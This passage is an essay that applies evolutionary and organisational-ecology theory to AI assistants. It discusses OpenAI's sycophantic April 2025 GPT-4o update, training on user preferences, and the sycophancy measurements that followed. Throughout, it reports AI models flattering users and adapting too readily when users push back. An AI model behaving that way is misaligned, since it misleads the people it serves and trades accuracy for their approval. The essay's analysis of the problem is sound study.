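The return to GG shows that gains can at least persist. OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic too, and it could have gone back further, but it kept GG for its skill at maths, science and coding. The flattery stayed because it was in the same weights as the skills. This resembles what biologists call hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome. But the return to GG doesn't show that OpenAI built on those gains, because nobody outside the company knows whether its next version started from GG's weights or only from parts of its recipe.

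The training method offers better evidence of accumulation. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposted a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o from the start. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little in science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

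Because GPT-4o was popular, engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some colleagues warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. So the method spread from version to version because users liked the versions made with it, and they liked the later versions more. This is a sort of cumulative selection in which the training method persists. It also makes GG's flattery less surprising. But the report doesn't describe what each update kept from the one before, and a few updates in a year is a short series.

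### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, which Anthropic had been running since 2022, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. It admitted it hadn't proactively announced the April update, because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle.

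OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5% of the time in OpenAI's targeted tests, while its successor, GPT-5, did so less than 6% of the time. In early measurements from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. These are OpenAI's own figures, and because they compare two products, they can't show whether each update to one product passed such a test.

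OpenAI has kept its promise about announcements inconsistently. An update to ChatGPT's voice on 7 June 2025 came with a "Known Limitations" section, as promised, which warned of odd changes in pitch and of sounds resembling adverts or background music. But the day before, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of o4-mini whose release it had never logged, and it logged the January 2026 cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time 25 days late. The log's 2026 entries for the Instant models mostly describe improvements, and none has a section on limitations.

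OpenAI published figures for some later updates. In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) it reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. A commentary from Georgetown Law (2025) objected that occasional blog posts with "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" are not enough, and asked for measurements over time. Such measurements would also have helped to settle how much GG and HH differed.

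The company's attitude to users' approval is less clear. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not count for too much. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* explains that the company also trains GPT-5's router partly on how often users prefer its answers, so approval can influence which model answers as well as how it answers. In October 2025, with competition growing, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a link to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the report that Low reposted, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of such training and could now enjoy its benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the increase in use as "a 'wow' bump".

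In June 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant and announced that it was now "more fun to talk to". *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had also become better at adapting when a user pushes back, instead of repeating its earlier approach. This is an improvement when the user is right, but a model that adapts too readily when the user is wrong is being sycophantic. The announcement, as Gangwar describes it, gives no figures for how often that happens.

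## Selection among products that last without reproducing

If GPT-4o counts as one individual, then in April 2025 OpenAI changed it and a few days later changed it back, without selecting it over anything. But some assistants close early while their rivals last for years, which looks like a kind of selection even if each assistant is a single changing individual. However, biologists usually read Lewontin's conditions as being about things that reproduce, and products don't reproduce, since updating ChatGPT doesn't create a second ChatGPT.

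### Fitness as persistence

In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed measuring fitness by how long a lineage lasts compared with others, rather than by offspring. A lineage usually lasts because its members reproduce, but it can also consist of one thing that lasts without reproducing.

Bouchard's main example is the quaking aspen, a North American tree. It can reproduce by seed, but it also sends out underground runners that come up as what look like new trees. These are really branches of the old tree, joined by a shared root system that carries nutrients to the newest stems. The largest grove is thought to cover more than 100 acres, and some groves have survived for thousands of years. Someone who counted only seedlings would rate such a grove poorly, even though it has outlasted nearly everything that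 grew around it.

The philosopher François Papale shares Bouchard's aim but rejects the example. In *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020), he points out that trunks in a grove produce more trunks. If the trunks vary, and some spread while others wither, they are reproducing in every sense that matters to selection. Bouchard avoids this conclusion only by reserving "reproduction" for genetically new individuals. Whether the example involves ordinary reproduction or only persistence therefore depends on whether the individuals are the trunks or the whole grove.

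The aspen, like an assistant, lasts because its parts are replaced, but it doesn't show that adaptation can arise without any reproduction.

### A billion cells and one survivor

Mammals are a clade, meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants. Clades can't reproduce. When one species of bat splits into two, mammals gain a species, but there isn't a second group of mammals. Most philosophers of biology have concluded that selection can't act on clades. Those who disagree have defended their view with a model based on a chemostat, a vessel in which bacteria grow while fresh liquid flows in and liquid containing cells flows out.

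Suppose the vessel holds a litre containing a billion cells. They all descend from a single cell, never exchange genes, and have more than enough food. Every cell divides in two, and the outflow then removes half of the cells. On average, a quarter of the original cells leave two daughters in the vessel, half leave one, and a quarter leave none.

We can choose any moment when the vessel is full and call each cell present, together with all its future descendants, a subclone. There are a billion subclones at the start. A subclone goes extinct when its last cell washes out, and nothing can replace it, so the number of subclones can only fall until one fills the vessel. This happens even if all the cells are alike, in which case each subclone has a 1 in a billion chance of being the last.

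Now suppose that one founding cell has a mutation that gives its line 1% more surviving daughters per generation. The line's chance of taking over rises to about 4%. (The other 96% of the time, it dies out by chance, usually while it is still small.) Someone who follows the cells will describe a takeover as a type reproducing faster, while someone who follows the subclones will describe it as one thing growing and outlasting its rivals. The winning subclone never reproduced, since there was one of it at the start and one at the end.

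Both descriptions are of the same events, but defenders of the second say it can explain why fast-growing subclones tend to win without specifying which of many possible mutations made them grow faster. The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a similar point about the First World War. One explanation is the chain of events that began with the assassin's shots in Sarajevo, and another is the rival alliances that made a war likely. Both can be true, but only the second explains why a war would probably have come without the assassination.

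A subclone can also last without growing fast. Some bacteria cling to the wall of the vessel, where the outflow doesn't reach them. Others have a high mutation rate, which harms most of the cells but makes it more likely that one will have a useful mutation when conditions change. The variety that saves such a subclone is a trait of the whole subclone, not of any one cell. Clades have traits like this too. In 1986 the palaeontologist David Jablonski found that having many species helped groups of marine clams and snails survive in ordinary times, but that groups spread over wide areas did better in the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous.

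These are useful models for a product. An assistant that comes installed on a phone is something like a bacterium on the wall, because it can keep its users without being better than its rivals. But the chemostat is limited as an argument for selection by persistence alone, since subclones last only because their cells reproduce. If the cells stopped dividing, the vessel would soon be empty.

### Memory in place of descent

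Papale tries to state what selection needs without mentioning reproduction. His minimal version has two conditions:

1. The members of a population vary in ways that affect their fitness, which he defines as their capacity to maintain or increase their type's share of the population.
2. The population has memory, meaning that the mix of types at one time is correlated with the mix at an earlier time.

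Heredity is one source of memory, because offspring resemble their parents. Survival is another, because a tortoise that is alive next year will still have the same shell. Papale needs the memory condition because selection has no lasting effect if the types it sorts are immediately reshuffled.

Papale borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau to show that memory doesn't require parents. A machine builds a batch of bacteria from chemicals, exposes them to a harsh environment and records which types do well. It then builds a second batch with more of the successful types, and repeats the process. No bacterium in the second batch descends from one in the first, but the population can still become better suited to its environment because the records provide the memory.

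A developer that returns to the base model for each new version works much like the machine. Staff record which candidates did well and use the records to build the next batch, but the new candidates do not inherit weights from the earlier ones. Under Papale's conditions, this would therefore count as selection whether or not successive versions of GPT-4o were parents and offspring, which OpenAI's published record does not settle.

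### Whether survivors can accumulate anything

The main objection to selection by persistence is that a population shrinks if its members die and nothing replaces them, and it will probably disappear before any member has acquired a complicated adaptation. Selection could then explain why the last survivors were of one type, but not how anything as intricate as an eye came to exist. Papale accepts this, so he adds regeneration as a third condition for the full process. Regeneration is a population's capacity to maintain or increase its size by producing new members in some way.

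Defenders of persistence reply that things that last longer have time to gather more changes, some of which help them last longer still. Suppose 1,000 things can't reproduce, and each starts with a 50% chance of surviving each year. Of the ordinary ones that survive a given year, one in ten acquires a feature that raises its chance to 90% a year from then on. After five years, about 82 remain, and about 64 of those have the feature, although none had it at the start. A thing with the feature survives nine more years on average, compared with one year for a thing that never acquires it, so it has nine times as many chances to acquire a second useful feature.

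The reply is partly right. Persistence has made a rare feature common and has given the products that have it more time to improve. But after 30 years only about five of the original 1,000 are left, and a second or third feature would have to appear before those were gone too. Papale reports a similar conclusion by Pierrick Bourrat, who argues that a population whose members survive without reproducing can evolve adaptations if it is large enough and changes often enough, but usually won't.

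Unlike these imaginary things, assistants don't have to become fewer over time, because companies keep launching new ones. But their population is tiny by comparison, and a few dozen products can't cover many combinations of features by luck. So if an assistant acquires an intricate set of features that work well together, the likelier explanation is what its developer did between updates.

### Organisations that change too slowly

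Sociologists had a version of this dispute about companies long before anyone had it about clades. In the 1970s, most theorists of organisations explained changes in an industry by the adaptation of its firms. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations are under strong pressures to stay as they are, so theorists should study competition and selection among them. On this view, if computer makers replace typewriter makers, it is mostly because the old firms fail and new ones start, and much less because the old firms learn to make computers.

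In Lewontin's terms, Hannan and Freeman thought that industries change variationally. According to Dollimore's *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique* (2013), they held that an organisation's features mostly reflect conditions at its founding. Organisational ecology, the research programme they started, therefore measures the rates at which organisations appear, change and fail.

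*Organizational Ecology*, a teaching text on the theory, explains that inertia is relative to the environment, so a firm that is too slow for a fast-moving market might be quick enough for a stable one. Inertia also applies only to an organisation's core features, which are its mission, authority structure, technology and marketing, so a bank can redecorate every branch in a year and still be inert.

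Inertia may itself result from selection. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved in a formal model that median inertia rises over time in a population that no newcomers enter. Selection for inertia is stronger when an organisation's structure is intricate and hard to see into, which makes sense if a change in one part can upset others that nobody was watching. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

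### Firms that compete and routines that are copied

If selection works on firms, something has to carry a successful firm's features forward. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen think routines do this. A routine is a group's learned capacity to act in a certain way when prompted. A firm's routines still exist on Sunday, when the building is empty, and the right cues set them going again on Monday. They spread when employees change jobs, when consultants pass on what they have seen, or when a firm builds a second plant modeled on the first.

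Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, use two terms from the philosopher David Hull. A replicator, such as a gene or a routine, is what gets copied. An interactor, such as an animal or a firm, interacts with its environment as a whole, and its success determines how much copying takes place. Hodgson and Knudsen give four conditions that any interactor w must meet. Let p(i, j) be the probability that i perishes if j does, and let ε be a small number.

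1. Each of w's own replicators, r, almost certainly perishes with it: p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε.
2. Each r is part of w's structure and meets the outside world through w.
3. Any replicator or interactor x outside w is largely independent of it: p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε.
4. The properties of w determine how many successors its replicators can expect.

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that a firm meets the conditions. When it goes bankrupt, its particular routines usually disappear too, while its customers and competitors carry on. A team within the firm generally fails the third condition, because it rarely survives the firm's collapse. Takeovers are harder to classify. Hodgson and Knudsen compare a firm that has been bought to Jonah inside the whale, swallowed but still alive, and suggest that a firm perishes only when it loses all its structure. They add that teams and routines seldom survive a merger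 intact.

By this test, GPT-4o wasn't an interactor. It fails the first condition because OpenAI's practice of training on what users prefer outlasted it. ChatGPT as a whole does better on the first condition but seems to fail the third, since it would probably not survive OpenAI's collapse unless another company bought it. The assistant corresponds to the team, and the company is the unit that competes. That result is reasonable if the question is how training methods spread, but it is less helpful for explaining why people use one assistant and not another, because Google's assistant could lose to its rivals while Google remained one of the largest companies in the world.

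### Whether firms breed

In *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2014), the philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz deny that organisational ecology is Darwinian. They object first to its definition of a population as the set of all organisations that share a certain form. A newspaper that changes so much that it loses this form leaves the set by definition, so the set can't evolve into anything new. A biological population can, because mating and descent hold it together however much its members change.

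Their second objection is that even if routines are copied, firms are the wrong sort of interactor. Successful animals have young that resemble them and belong to the same breeding population, which is fairly isolated from others, so a new trait has time to establish itself. They write that firms "do not 'breed true' and, indeed, do not breed at all", and they see no reason to think that routines pass mainly between firms of the same kind.

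Denise Dollimore, a management scholar, accepts the first objection. She agrees that a population defined as a set can't evolve, and that Hannan and Freeman described how some firms are eliminated but not how variety is renewed. But she calls their theory incomplete rather than un-Darwinian, and thinks that adding routines as replicators would complete it. She also rejects having to choose between adaptation and selection, because a firm can adapt by changing its routines and then pass the changed routines on. Hodgson, in *Understanding Organizational Evolution*, agrees, and notes that Hannan and Freeman's position softened and that later work in their tradition gave adaptation a larger role.

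Her answer to the second objection, also called *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (Dollimore, 2013), gives examples of firms that reproduce. (The journal posted these papers online before printing them, so the dates are out of order.) Employees leave to start similar companies and take what they know with them. Researchers studying the hard-disk industry found that know-how from the parent firm affected whether such spin-offs survived. Franchises are an even clearer case, since a new branch of McDonald's has to copy the formula exactly. Dollimore also accuses Reydon and Scholz of demanding a close analogy with biology, when the claim is only that both domains share some very general features.

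She is right that some firms have offspring, so "do not breed at all" is too strong. But a few spin-offs don't make an industry into a population held together by descent. For that, new firms would have to get their routines mainly from parents within the industry and resemble those parents more than they resemble unrelated competitors. The AI industry has at least one famous spin-off, Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Google's Gemini has no such descent from OpenAI, yet it is hard to argue that Claude resembles ChatGPT more than Gemini does. Methods spread so easily between these companies that parentage makes little difference.

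The dispute is partly over who may use the word "Darwinian", and it doesn't need to be settled before considering assistants. Papale's minimal conditions don't require reproduction, so products can meet them even if Reydon and Scholz are right about firms. The conditions do require variation that matters and some form of memory, and frequent updates make it uncertain whether assistants have that memory.

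### How long an assistant stays the same

Hannan and Freeman assumed that organisations change too slowly to keep up with changes in their environments. The table compares how long some product names have lasted with how often the developer changed the product behind each one.

| Name | How long it lasted | Changes under the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, as ChatGPT's default | About 3 months, May to August 2026 | Two updates, 27 days apart |
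| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 21 months, May 2024 to February 2026 | Six updates between August 2024 and April 2025, on average 51 days apart |
| "deepseek-chat" | At least 26 months, to July 2026 | 11 changes of model, about one every two months |
| ChatGPT | Four years so far, since November 2022 | All of OpenAI's changes above, and many more |

By these figures, an assistant's behaviour changes readily. If a product can change before its users leave, adaptation will produce much of the change that Hannan and Freeman attributed to selection.

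The companies' core features may change less than their products do. OpenAI repeatedly changed GPT-4o's manner but kept treating users' approval as a guide to what to build, and organisational ecologists expect that kind of feature to be inert. Some customers, such as programmers who rely on dated snapshots, also want their models to change less. If enough customers prefer stability, selection could favour it among AI products too.

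### What serves as memory when the weights go

Selection among products has a lasting effect only if the trait that attracts users persists after they arrive. Suppose assistants are scored each month on how often they flatter people, and the correlation between one month's scores and the next month's is 0.8. If each month's scores depend only on the previous month's, the correlation after six months is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If the spread of scores also stays the same, an assistant that scored 10 points above average in January would, on average, score only 2.6 points above it in July. Users who switched to it in January for its flattery would by then have an assistant that is fairly ordinary in this respect. With a monthly correlation of 0.98, the expected lead after six months is still 8.9 points.

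Nobody has published such a series for the main assistants, but the individual cases suggest that some traits last only a short time. The flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, too briefly for many people to have switched companies because of it. Anyone who chose an assistant in May 2026 for how it handled conversations about self-harm would have had to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its rivals again after the June update.

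A developer that starts again from the base model can still pass a trait to the new weights through its training data, reward signals and test results, which act like the records kept by Charbonneau's machine. When DeepSeek began serving V4.1 Flash under the name V4 Flash, whatever carried over must have come mostly from DeepSeek's data and methods, or from users, who brought the same prompts and expectations to the new model.

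The notes that ChatGPT keeps about its users are another kind of memory. The longer an assistant has been in use, the more notes it accumulates, which gives its users a reason to stay. This is perhaps the best example of a product whose age helps it last longer.

The market is therefore much better at selecting traits that change slowly than traits that change quickly. It can sort assistants by price, reputation, distribution and the notes they hold, and by how their developers choose updates. It can hardly select a tone of voice that will be gone in seven weeks. A developer's A/B test can, because it compares versions while they are still in use. But if a company always releases the version users rate highest, its assistant may be a little more flattering than its rivals after every update, even though no single version lasts. Selection among products could then favour that way of choosing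 updates.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of selection by persistence is the closure of products, such as the companion app Soulmate. If ChatGPT is the product, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o was not a closure, because ChatGPT remained open. A closure counts as selection only if the product's traits helped to cause it. An assistant might instead close because its owner ran out of money on an unrelated project.

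The small number of products makes closures hard to interpret. Suppose six of 12 assistants have some feature, and three assistants without it close in a year. This would be weak evidence that the feature protected the others, because if the three had closed at random, there would still be a 1 in 11 chance that all of them lacked the feature. A convincing case would require many more closures, over several years.

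Changes in use can also help test for selection, which would lead assistants with a certain trait to gain share from those without it, after allowing for price and for which app comes installed. Share is a better measure than number of users because the number of people using AI has been growing. In the chemostat, one subclone can grow only if others shrink, but in a growing market every assistant can gain users at once, so a product may gain users for years while losing share.

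Some of the relevant evidence comes from OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025, in which users came back more often to the flattering version. This suggests that flattery affects how much people use an assistant, at least in the short run. The test didn't measure whether users would have left a rival for the flattering version, or whether they would still have liked it in the autumn. Answering those questions would take records of the same people's use of several assistants, matched by date to measurements of each assistant's behavior.

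The third sign is copying. If selection is spreading features from one product to another, developers should copy more from assistants that are gaining users than from those that are losing them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The dates fit either imitation or two companies working on the same idea at the same time, so a test would need many features and a record of which product had each one first. It would also need to cover features that nobody copied, including those of assistants that closed.

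A feature spreads mainly by imitation if developers copy it faster than users switch products, and mainly by the growth of one product if users switch faster. Market shares may barely change if rivals copy the feature within a month, but if copying takes two years, the first assistant to have it may have taken most of the users by then.
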